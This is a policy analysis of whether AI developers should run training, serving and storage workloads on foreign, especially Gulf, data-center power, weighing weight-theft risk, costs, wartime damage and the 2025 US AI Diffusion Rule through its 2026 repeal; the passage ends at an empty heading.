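In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that these included some models that advanced the frontier. The figure counts both pre-training and reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Classifying every model below 10²⁶ operations as "non-frontier" would therefore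 have let some of the year's most valuable weights go abroad.

A reply to backslashN notes that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more compute. A high compute figure may still identify some models that obviously need protection, but a low one can't show that a model is safe to send. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has said the company now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations. That would cover more models, but any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, a model that took 10²⁶ operations one year could be matched with about 3.5 × 10²⁵ the next.

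Pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training, is a better guide to what the computation achieved. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so one model could be far more useful to a thief than another with the same loss.

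### A model superseded a year ago

Suppose a developer released a one-trillion-parameter model in spring 2025, replaced it in December 2025 and now wants to serve it abroad.

On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison, which uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, with a score of 368. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which no public proprietary model had reached before about September 1. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which no public proprietary model had reached before June. The old model must therefore score below both, so even a thief unwilling to use a Chinese model could download something better for free.

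The old model also passes the check on age, since it was released about a year and a half ago. The remaining checks require information that isn't in any public index. The developer has to test the model for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed, confirm with its own private tests that the model really is weaker, and check whether any current model was built from the same base. If the model passes these checks too, the risk from theft is low, even though the weights are stored in plaintext on hundreds of machines.

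Being superseded isn't enough to justify weaker protection for a model. Claude Fable 5.1 should get the same protection as a frontier model for now, even though Fable 5.2 has overtaken it. Fable 5.1 was level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index when Kimi's weights came out in November, so it wasn't clearly weaker, and three months is less than the minimum wait. Its name also suggests that it is closely related to the current leader.

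### Small models distilled from large ones

Theft of a small model can be harmful even if the model costs little to run and scores below its developer's flagship. If the developer distilled it from a frontier model, it may have much of that model's ability, especially on the tasks it was trained to imitate. It can also be so new that the best open-weight models have had no time to overtake it.

A non-frontier model's smaller size makes it much easier to steal. A model with 30 billion parameters in a 4-bit format takes up 15 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick and crosses a connection of 10 gigabits per second in 12 seconds. A thief who hid the file in 1% of a busy site's text traffic, at 40 kilobytes per second, would finish in a little over four days. A cap on outgoing data that protects a frontier model for most of a year therefore gives a model this small almost no protection.

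A distilled model therefore has to pass the same four checks as any other model. If it fails, the developer should treat it as a frontier model whose file is unusually easy to move.

### Ratings for storage and less valuable work

These ratings assume that the keys to stored files never leave the home country, that the older model has passed all four checks, and that the developer keeps its secret training methods out of the data and test work.

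| | Encrypted storage | Serving a non-frontier model | Data processing and test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complete artifact on site | Full model or checkpoint, unreadable | Full older, small or open-weight model | Data, tasks and model outputs; no secret weights |
| Form, and who holds the keys | Encrypted; keys only at home | Plaintext in chip memory; keys in use on site | Plaintext while in use |
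| Time on site | Months or years | As long as customers use it | Days to months |
| Number of copies | A few | Possibly hundreds | Varies |
| People and software with access | Technicians and storage administrators, without keys | Operators and technicians | Operators, technicians and the programs under test |
| Normal outbound traffic | Almost none, except when restoring a backup | Text to customers | Cleaned data or test results, to the developer |
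| How long it stays valuable | Until rivals match the model | Little value left | Months or years for good data and tasks |
| Shortest time to remove a full copy | About 13 minutes per TB at 10 gigabits per second, but useless without the key | Seconds to minutes | No secret weights to remove |
| **Theft** | Low | Low | Low for weights; medium for data and tasks |
| **Compelled disclosure** | Low | Low for weights; customers' data may be exposed | Low for weights; medium for data and tasks |
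| **Sabotage** | Low | Low if the developer checks outputs; otherwise medium | Medium, because false data or results could spoil training at home |
| **Loss of service** | Low if another backup exists; otherwise high | Low if other sites have spare capacity; otherwise medium | Low if the work can restart elsewhere |

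## Choosing which workloads to place on foreign power

A developer could avoid these risks by turning down every foreign site, so foreign power is worth using only if its benefits justify the risks. Its value depends less on its price than on how soon it becomes available and how much of the developer's work is allowed to run on it.

### Price and speed

Suppose electricity costs a developer 3 cents per kilowatt-hour less at a site abroad than at home. A 1-gigawatt (GW) load running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the developer would save about $263 million a year.

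The computing itself costs far more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's spending on rented computing in 2025 at $16.3 billion. Its capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW that year. If its average capacity was halfway between those figures, a gigawatt cost about $13 billion for the year, including chips, buildings and electricity, and the discount would have saved 2% of that. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, and OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW by the end of the year. That is roughly $5 billion per gigawatt, which is probably too low because Anthropic had less capacity earlier in the year. Even at that price, the discount would save only about 5%.

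Getting connected sooner is worth more than cheaper electricity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million over its lifetime, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. They put the American price at about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so by their figures a 3-cent discount would be worth around $176 million, which a delay of about four months would cancel out.

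On the same figures, a developer that could quickly get 1 GW in its own country at double the usual price would pay an extra 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $657 million a year. That is 5% of what OpenAI paid per gigawatt, and it seems a reasonable price for keeping an unreleased model out of another state's reach.

Placing workloads abroad may not save money. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the research organization GovAI, compares the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in the UAE and the United States. Total costs were similar, and energy was cheaper in the United States. GovAI calls the estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the UAE. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to connect to the grid.

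Cheap capital is a better argument for the Gulf than cheap power. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) argues that Gulf investors can finance data centers more cheaply than American technology companies can. Cutting the interest rate on $26 billion by one percentage point saves about as much each year as the discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour on a gigawatt of power. But a developer can take Gulf money without building in the Gulf. The paper notes that G42 already runs a data center in Texas.

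Even before the war with Iran, the UAE connected data centers only slightly faster than the United States. Connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to Just Security. The figures come from the model by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who also estimate 34 months for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Of the ten countries they studied, only the UAE was faster than the United States.

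Those estimates assume a favorable location in each country, such as Texas, and exclude the time needed to get permits and a source of power. A developer that can't find such a location at home could gain much more than two months by going abroad. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the model's ranking of returns, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. Foreign power is therefore most useful to a developer that has already taken every site it can get at home where it could build quickly.

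Such a developer should also consider generating its own power. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors say that gas turbines beside an American data center can bring it online a year or more sooner. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency doubts that this route is faster for large numbers of sites, because turbines are scarce and a reliable on-site supply needs, by its estimate, 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses.

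### What the war did to Gulf data centers

Drone strikes in March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain and cut their power, Fortune (2026) reported. Fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Brookings. Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that the Bahrain service went down again three weeks later, after more drone attacks. In July, Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March and that missiles had just hit the Bahrain sites again.

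Amazon could offer its customers servers in other parts of the world. A developer that went abroad because it was short of power may have no spare servers elsewhere.

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modeled a short and a long version of the war. In the short version, construction takes six months longer, construction costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. Returns in the UAE then fall from 3.5% above American levels to 1.7% below them. In the long version, the delay is a year, the cost increase is 20%, insurance is 1%, and returns fall to 7.8% below American levels.

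Even the long version may underestimate the cost of insurance. The same paper cites an estimate that war cover in the Gulf had risen to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that was an annual price and the developer insured the whole site, it would pay at least five times what the model assumes. Some financial measures of risk in the region have since settled, so the price may have come down.

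### How developers divide their computing

How much work can go abroad depends on how much of it uses secret weights. Published figures for that share differ, partly because they measure different things.

Brookings collects three views from outside the AI companies. The IEA says that AI's energy use has already "shifted decisively from training to inference". The consulting firm McKinsey expects inference to overtake training only in 2027. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, called the trend unclear because high demand might also encourage developers to train larger models.

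Figures for individual developers show a larger share for research. The OpenAI estimate below comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A separate Epoch AI breakdown covers Anthropic's 2025 spending and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) provides the newest figure and reports how Anthropic divided an $8.9 billion computing bill.

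| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The IEA and the developers could both be right. The IEA's statement covers all AI, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Many of the other users run models without training large ones. Inference also includes generating rollouts and running models for a developer's own researchers, which companies probably count as research in their accounts.

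The companies' way of counting is more useful for choosing sites, because rollouts and internal research often use unreleased weights. The IEA's statement does not mean that most of a frontier developer's work could safely go abroad.

### A developer that needs 10 gigawatts

Consider a developer that needs 10 GW. It uses 3 GW for training and for research on unreleased weights, and 5 GW to serve its frontier models to customers. The remaining 2 GW runs models that pass the test for non-frontier, along with data cleaning and test environments. The amount it can send abroad depends on the rule it follows:

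- If all frontier weights have to stay at home, it can send 2 GW of work abroad.
- If only unreleased weights have to stay, it can send 7 GW.
- If nothing has to stay, it can send all 10 GW.

The developer therefore needs 8 GW at home under the first rule and 3 GW under the second. If it has 8 GW, it does not need to send frontier weights abroad. If it has 5 GW, it must serve some frontier customers from abroad, turn them away or cut its research.

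The example makes foreign sites look more useful than they probably are, because real developers seem to spend a larger share on research. The next table uses the spending shares reported for OpenAI and Anthropic as a rough guide to power use. It assumes that all research involves unreleased weights, and it splits the remaining power between frontier serving and other work in the example's 5-to-2 ratio. For Anthropic in 2026, it assumes that serving takes 30% and research takes the rest.

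| Division of 10 GW | Research and training | Frontier serving | Other work | Abroad if frontier weights stay | Abroad if only unreleased weights stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 3 GW | 5 GW | 2 GW | 2 GW | 7 GW |
| Like OpenAI in 2025 | 5 GW | 3.6 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.4 GW | 5 GW |
| Like Anthropic in 2025 | 6 GW | 2.9 GW | 1.1 GW | 1.1 GW | 4 GW |
| Like Anthropic in early 2026 | 7 GW | 2.1 GW | 0.9 GW | 0.9 GW | 3 GW |

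The last two columns are probably a little low, because companies may count data cleaning and test environments as research even though both could be done abroad. But a developer that divides its computing as Anthropic did in early 2026 would still need about 7 GW at home under the looser rule, so foreign power would help it much less than the original example suggests.

### Five ways to use the foreign power

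The same developer, with its original split of 3, 5 and 2 GW, could arrange its work in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Power used abroad | Weights exposed there | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send only older models and other less valuable work | Up to 2 GW | None of much value | Possibly too little work to fill the site | The developer misjudges a model's value |
| Also serve some frontier customers abroad, on protected hardware | 2 to 7 GW | Released frontier models | Slower updates and more physical security | The host defeats the hardware's protection |
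| Move all serving abroad and use the freed power at home for training | 7 GW | Released frontier models | Converting the home sites | An outage abroad cuts off every customer |
| Train abroad and bring the weights home | Up to 3 GW | Unreleased models, plus training methods | Securing a site where many people need access | Someone copies the model before its release |
| Split each frontier model between home and abroad | About 3.3 GW of serving | Part of each model | Much slower answers | Losing either site stops both |

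Sending only the less valuable work abroad is the easiest arrangement to reverse. If a missile destroys the site or the host becomes hostile, the developer loses some customers of its older models, but it can restart the data work elsewhere and its frontier models keep running.

The risk of weight theft doesn't grow in proportion to the power used to serve frontier models abroad. The first group of chips holds a complete model, so 1 GW of frontier serving exposes the same weights as 5 GW. More racks add more chances for a mistake, but most of the exposure comes with the first one. Sending frontier weights abroad for 200 megawatts is therefore a poor trade, and a developer that does send them should get much more power in return.

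A company could also serve each new model only at home for the first few months, when rivals have had the least time to catch up, and send it abroad later. This would keep the newest weights out of the host's reach, but the home sites would need enough power to meet the surge in demand after a release. Customers far from those sites would also face a longer delay. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors say this matters little for most current uses of AI, though it may matter more for robots or live translation.

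#### Moving all serving abroad

This arrangement exposes the same models, but in principle, moving 5 GW of frontier serving and 2 GW of other work abroad would also free 7 GW at home for more training.

The real gain would be smaller. A training run needs many chips with very fast connections between them, which a serving site may lack. Epoch AI notes that a developer may also be unable to switch machines to research if cloud companies use them to sell access to its models through their own services, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's. It estimates that these machines made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, which would be 1 GW in the example.

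An outage would also hurt more, because every paying customer would depend on the foreign sites. In the model by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, a full 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, losing 5 GW of serving for four months would cost almost $40 billion. Amazon's Gulf servers had been offline for about that long by July. The developer could stop training and serve customers from home again, but only if it had kept its domestic sites ready for serving. Spreading the foreign sites over several countries would limit the loss from any one attack, but it would also put a copy of the weights within reach of more governments.

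#### Training abroad and bringing the weights home

A developer can move a finished model home in minutes, but this only protects against later theft. Someone may already have copied the weights during the months of training.

Moving final training runs abroad may also free little power. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If the same share held in the example, final runs would use an average of 0.3 of the 3 GW. A run needs its power all at once, so sending it abroad could still relieve a shortage for a few months. The share may have risen since 2024 as reinforcement learning has grown.

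To use much more than 0.3 GW, the developer would also have to send its experiments abroad, along with the methods for future models. This arrangement makes sense mainly for a developer that can't find even 3 GW at home.

### Splitting one model across borders

A developer might hope to use foreign power without giving any one country a working model. It could keep the model's first and last layers at home and put the middle two-thirds abroad. If the layers use similar amounts of power, about 3.3 GW of a 5 GW serving load would then be abroad.

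A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the home site has to send its intermediate results abroad and wait for a response. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip between sites 10,000 kilometers apart takes at least 100 milliseconds.

Suppose the model normally takes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second for each user. An extra 100 milliseconds per token lowers the rate to about 8 tokens per second. A 1,000-token answer would then take two minutes instead of 20 seconds, and an AI agent's 20,000-token task would take 40 minutes instead of less than 7. In ordinary serving from a distant site, the user waits for the round trip only about once per request.

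The chips can work on other requests during each trip. But to produce a million tokens per second, the site would have to handle 120,000 conversations at once instead of 20,000, and each one takes up memory. Some techniques reduce the delay by using a small model to predict several tokens, which the large model then checks together. If each trip produced four tokens on average, the extra delay per token would fall to 25 milliseconds. Splitting every layer between the two countries would be far too slow, because a model with 60 layers would need 60 round trips, or 6 seconds, for each token.

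A split is most practical with a neighboring country, because delay depends heavily on distance. Between sites 1,000 kilometers apart, the round trip takes only 10 milliseconds, and the 1,000-token answer takes 30 seconds. A neighboring country may also be a close ally that the developer already trusts.

The link also creates a security problem. If the model passes 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes each from one layer to the next, 20 kilobytes cross the border in each direction for every token. At a million tokens per second, that is 160 gigabits per second, about 5,000 times the data in the text itself. The third of the model kept at home would take up about 170 GB in a 4-bit format. A thief who had broken into the home site could hide those layers in 1% of the outgoing traffic and finish sending them in under 15 minutes. A cap on outgoing data low enough to prevent this would also stop the model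 from working.

A host that holds most of the model may not need to steal the missing layers. It would see what goes into and comes out of its part, so a capable AI company could probably train replacements for the rest. The cost is uncertain, but this should get easier as the share kept at home shrinks. Keeping more layers at home is therefore safer, but it uses less foreign power.

Splitting a model between two sites also makes it less reliable. If each site works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the split model works only about 98% of the time. A political dispute that closes the link would stop both halves. A split seems worth considering for slow batch work, but a poor way to run a public service.

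Training can tolerate distance between sites better than serving can, because the sites can process large batches instead of waiting for one token at a time. But splitting the training of the largest models this way is still a research direction, and the layers held abroad would belong to an unreleased model.

### Would a shortage push frontier work abroad anyway?

A company that runs short of computing may abandon a rule that keeps frontier weights at home. Once the foreign site exists, managers will see working chips there while researchers at home wait for some. At OpenAI's average cost for 2025, leaving 1 GW idle wastes about $250 million a week, almost as much as an electricity discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour saves in a year.

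Developers are already paying heavily for whatever computing capacity they can get. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The cost of short-term capacity turned the previous quarter's profit into a loss, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and his co-authors that if there is power to plug a chip into, "you’re going to get demand, whatever the power costs". A company under that much pressure might well decide that one training run abroad is an acceptable exception.

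Some officials may want frontier training to move abroad. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who thought the most powerful training site in 2029 could be in the UAE.

Moving less valuable work abroad frees power at home, so at first the developer has no need to send frontier work abroad too. But growth eventually uses up the freed power. Suppose the developer in the example starts with 10 GW at home, all of it in use. If it sends only the 2 GW of less valuable work abroad, the remaining 8 GW of frontier work can grow by a quarter before the home sites are full again. If it also moves frontier serving, the 3 GW of training and research can more than triple.

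| Growth of the work kept at home | Home is full again after moving 2 GW | Home is full again after moving 7 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | About 4 months | About 21 months |
| Triples every year | About 2.5 months | About 13 months |

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. That pace will be harder to keep up at 10 GW, so the slower rate may be more realistic. But in all four cases, the relief lasts less than the two years it takes to connect a new American data center. The reply therefore works only if the developer has already started building at home when it signs the foreign deal.

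Just Security warned in 2025 that computing capacity in the Gulf might ease the political pressure to fix American permitting and energy problems. It suggested requiring cloud companies to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, or making later stages of the Gulf deals depend on equal progress at home.

Building 1 GW at home for each gigawatt abroad might not be enough. In the example, an equal split of the 10 GW satisfies the rule that only unreleased weights must stay at home, which requires 3 GW there, but breaks the stricter rule, which requires 8 GW. If a developer divides its work as Anthropic did in early 2026, an equal split breaks even the looser rule. The developer's mix of work should determine the ratio. Under the stricter rule in the example, that means 4 GW at home for every gigawatt abroad.

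A developer has other uses for idle foreign chips. It could rent them out. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. The developer could also use some of the chips to serve customers, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. But many of those customers will want the newest models, and the developer is trying to resist pressure to run those abroad.

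The objection is therefore strongest when a foreign site is larger than its approved work requires. If the developer in the example keeps all frontier weights at home but builds 5 GW abroad, 3 GW will have no permitted use and will be expensive to leave idle. The developer would do better to build 2 GW, negotiate the right to rent out any capacity it can't fill, and expand only as the approved work grows.

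## What US law has allowed abroad, from the 2025 rule to its repeal

A developer that chooses to keep its frontier weights at home can change that policy as soon as it runs short of power, but it can't change a law so easily. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that set different conditions for training, serving and storing frontier models abroad. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and repealed it on November 19, 2026.

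The rule is still the fullest attempt to write these distinctions into law, and its gaps show what a company's own policy or a future law would have to cover.

### Which weights the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports by sorting goods and know-how into numbered classes. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a class for model weights, 4E091. The class covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and left out models that anyone can download, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

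The threshold could also rise over time. Under the rule's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. A company could ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt.

This resembles the capability check for a non-frontier model, but it converts capability into computation, and the number of operations needed to match a model depends on whose training methods one assumes. Training compute is a poor test anyway. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, 4E091 would not have covered their weights even if BIS had enforced the rule.

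For the models it covered, the rule required a license to send the weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse the license if the recipient or its parent company had its headquarters outside a list of favored countries. The list had the United States and 18 others, including Japan, Norway, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It left out the UAE, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.

An exemption for companies from the listed countries let an American developer send weights to its own site abroad without a license if the site met certain security conditions. The site could be anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The exemption therefore depended more on the company's nationality than on the site's location, which makes sense if the worry is a foreign company obtaining the weights, but less sense if the worry is the host government.

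The rule also closed some loopholes. A model trained abroad on American chips fell under the same controls as one trained in the United States, and so did any fine-tuned or quantized version of it. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies from listed countries, but not short-term contractors.

### How it separated training, serving and storage

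A company that wanted to install many chips in an unlisted country could apply to become an approved operator (the rule's term was "validated end user"). Once approved, it didn't need a license for each shipment, but it had to follow a list of conditions. Paragraphs 7 and 8 of that list governed what the operator could do with 4E091 models. The table shows those conditions alongside the earlier theft ratings.

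| Work at an approved American operator's site in the UAE | Under the 2025 rule | Rating for theft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 4E091 model | Needed permission, even for part of the training | Medium at best |
| Fine-tuning one | Allowed, up to 25% of the original training operations | Medium at best |
| Generating rollouts for one | Not mentioned | Medium at best |
| Serving one to customers | Allowed, if the site met the security conditions | Medium at best |
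| Storing one, encrypted or not | Allowed, if the site met the security conditions | Low if encrypted and the keys stay at home |
| Using models outside 4E091 | No control on the weights | Low only if the model passes the four checks |

The rule was strictest about training. An approved operator couldn't train a 4E091 model "in whole or in part" outside the listed countries without permission from BIS, even if it did only the pre-training there. It also couldn't rent out computing for training such a model to a company from an unlisted country, wherever the machines were.

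The allowance for fine-tuning was generous. If a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the developer could use another 5 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it in the UAE. 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five months to do that much work. The limit on operations probably served to stop companies from relabeling a training run as fine-tuning. It did little to reduce what a thief could take, because the whole model would be on site.

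Generating rollouts is inference, which the rule allowed, but it is also a large part of reinforcement learning, and paragraph 7 prohibited training even "in part". It was therefore unclear whether the rule allowed this, and a cautious lawyer would have asked BIS.

Serving was the least restricted. Paragraph 7 allowed operators to offer access to models through a programming interface and to rent out computing for inference. Under the same paragraph, BIS would restrict these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. Paragraph 8 still applied, because a site must hold a model's weights to serve it.

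Under paragraph 8, an operator could keep 4E091 weights in an unlisted country if a company from a listed country either owned or operated the facility. A campus that G42 owned and an American company ran could have passed this part of the test. The paragraph did not distinguish between plaintext and encrypted weights. Separately, the general export regulations do not count sending some end-to-end encrypted files as an export, provided that no third party gets the means to decrypt them. This might have helped a developer that only wanted a backup site.

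The rule also made no distinction between released and unreleased models. A developer could have run an unreleased model in the UAE for its own researchers, because that is also inference. A company that copied the rule into its own policy would need to add a separate condition for unreleased weights.

### The security conditions

Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 set out how to protect a site that stored 4E091 weights. Operators had until January 15, 2026 to comply.

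Paragraph 14 required operators to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Operators had to treat weights and secret training techniques as information whose loss would do severe harm. They also needed ways to detect hardware tampering and procedures to prevent the seizure of chips.

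Some of the rule's physical requirements look modest next to the SL5 draft. The rule prohibited windows in the core server areas and borrowed three sections from the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms that hold classified information. The operator could choose between guards patrolling around the clock and an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Copying 1 TB at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, which is less than that response time.

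Paragraph 15 came closer to the calculation a site needs, which is how long it would take to transfer the weights out. The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, it had to work out how much output legitimate use required, then monitor the output and enforce that limit. If a thief could extract the weights through the interface in six months or less, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined programming interface and had to secure it against extraction.

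Copying a 1 TB model out over six months takes about 63 kilobytes per second, which is enough to send text to roughly 320 people at once. Any public service would exceed this rate, so it would have had to use the narrow interface. For busy sites, the rule relied on inspection and good design rather than forcing them to send out less text than their customers wanted. That is reasonable, but it means six months was never a guaranteed minimum time for a theft.

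Paragraph 18 required operators to vet people before giving them unescorted access and to run a program for detecting insider threats. Operators had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country, and give extra vetting to former employees of companies from those countries. The paragraph had no equivalent exclusion for people who had worked for the host country's own intelligence service.

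None of the three paragraphs covered a host government ordering staff to hand over weights. The closest is the mention of chip seizure, which concerns the hardware. A site in the UAE could therefore have met every security condition in these paragraphs and still have deserved a high rating for compelled disclosure. For some operators, however, the rule also required an arrangement between the two governments, in which BIS could have negotiated protection for weights.

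### The caps on computing power abroad

The rule also limited how much computing power an approved operator could place abroad. A company from a listed country that held the broadest kind of approval could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and at most 7% in any one unlisted country. An American company with this approval also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

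Under these limits, and assuming equally efficient chips everywhere, the developer that needs 10 GW could have placed up to 5 GW outside the United States, including at most 2.5 GW in unlisted countries and 0.7 GW in the UAE. It could have sent its 2 GW of less valuable work to unlisted countries, but only by dividing it among at least three of them. Moving all 7 GW of serving and other work abroad would have broken the 50% cap. A single company would have needed about 71 GW in total to fill the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi by itself.

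Emirati companies faced a different limit, measured in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. An approved national operator could have reached 5.064 billion TPP in one country by 2027, equal to about 320,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, those would draw around 450 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they would have reached the limit while drawing less power.

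The caps were a crude way to protect weights because they counted chips regardless of what ran on them. Serving a free model used up the same allowance as serving an unreleased one. The first group of chips running a model already exposes a complete copy of its weights, so a developer could have stayed far below 7% and still had them stolen. The caps also applied to the owner of the chips, so a developer that rented its computing would have been affected only through its cloud providers.

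The caps were better suited to keeping bargaining power in the United States. A company with three-quarters of its computing there and in friendly countries could more easily leave a hostile host country, and would be less tempted to send its best model there for lack of computing elsewhere.

### The arguments over the rule

Biden administration officials called the controls necessary for national security and foreign policy, according to Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks. Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reports that they also wanted to keep American companies ahead of Chinese competitors. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the changes would ease exports to places that raised no security concerns and build "secure ecosystems" for AI elsewhere.

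Chip and technology companies widely criticized the rule, and NVIDIA was among the most outspoken. BIS largely agreed with them when it abandoned the rule under President Trump. According to Kharon, BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The diplomatic complaint has some merit. Poland is a NATO ally, but under the rule a Polish company would have faced a presumption of denial for frontier weights, while a Spanish one would not. The complaint about innovation is harder to judge, because the rule was repealed before its caps could restrict anyone.

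But both complaints were mostly about chips, and neither gives a reason to think that an unreleased model is safe in any country that can supply the electricity. BIS could have dropped the caps and kept a narrower control on where companies train and store their most valuable weights. That would have needed a better definition of those weights than the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and perhaps the weakness of the existing one made it easier for BIS to drop the control on weights altogether.

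### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to take effect, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The same day, it issued guidance on diverted chips and on the use of American chips to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

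The class 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, but nobody enforced it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this enforcement gap also unintentionally made it possible for companies headquartered in China to get advanced chips at sites outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance to close the gap, but did not require data centers to stop using the chips they already had.

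In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from two restricted country groups, D:3 and D:4, to a favored one, A:5, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Ticaret Bakanlığı BAE'ye yönelik ihracat kontrollerini hafifletiyor* (2026). The Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licenses for advanced AI chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon and xAI among those that benefit. The Commerce Department cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February.

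BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its risks to national security.

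The replacement rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091. The repeal left in place two hardware provisions of the old framework, an exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made advanced chips.

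### What the November rule means for a site in the UAE

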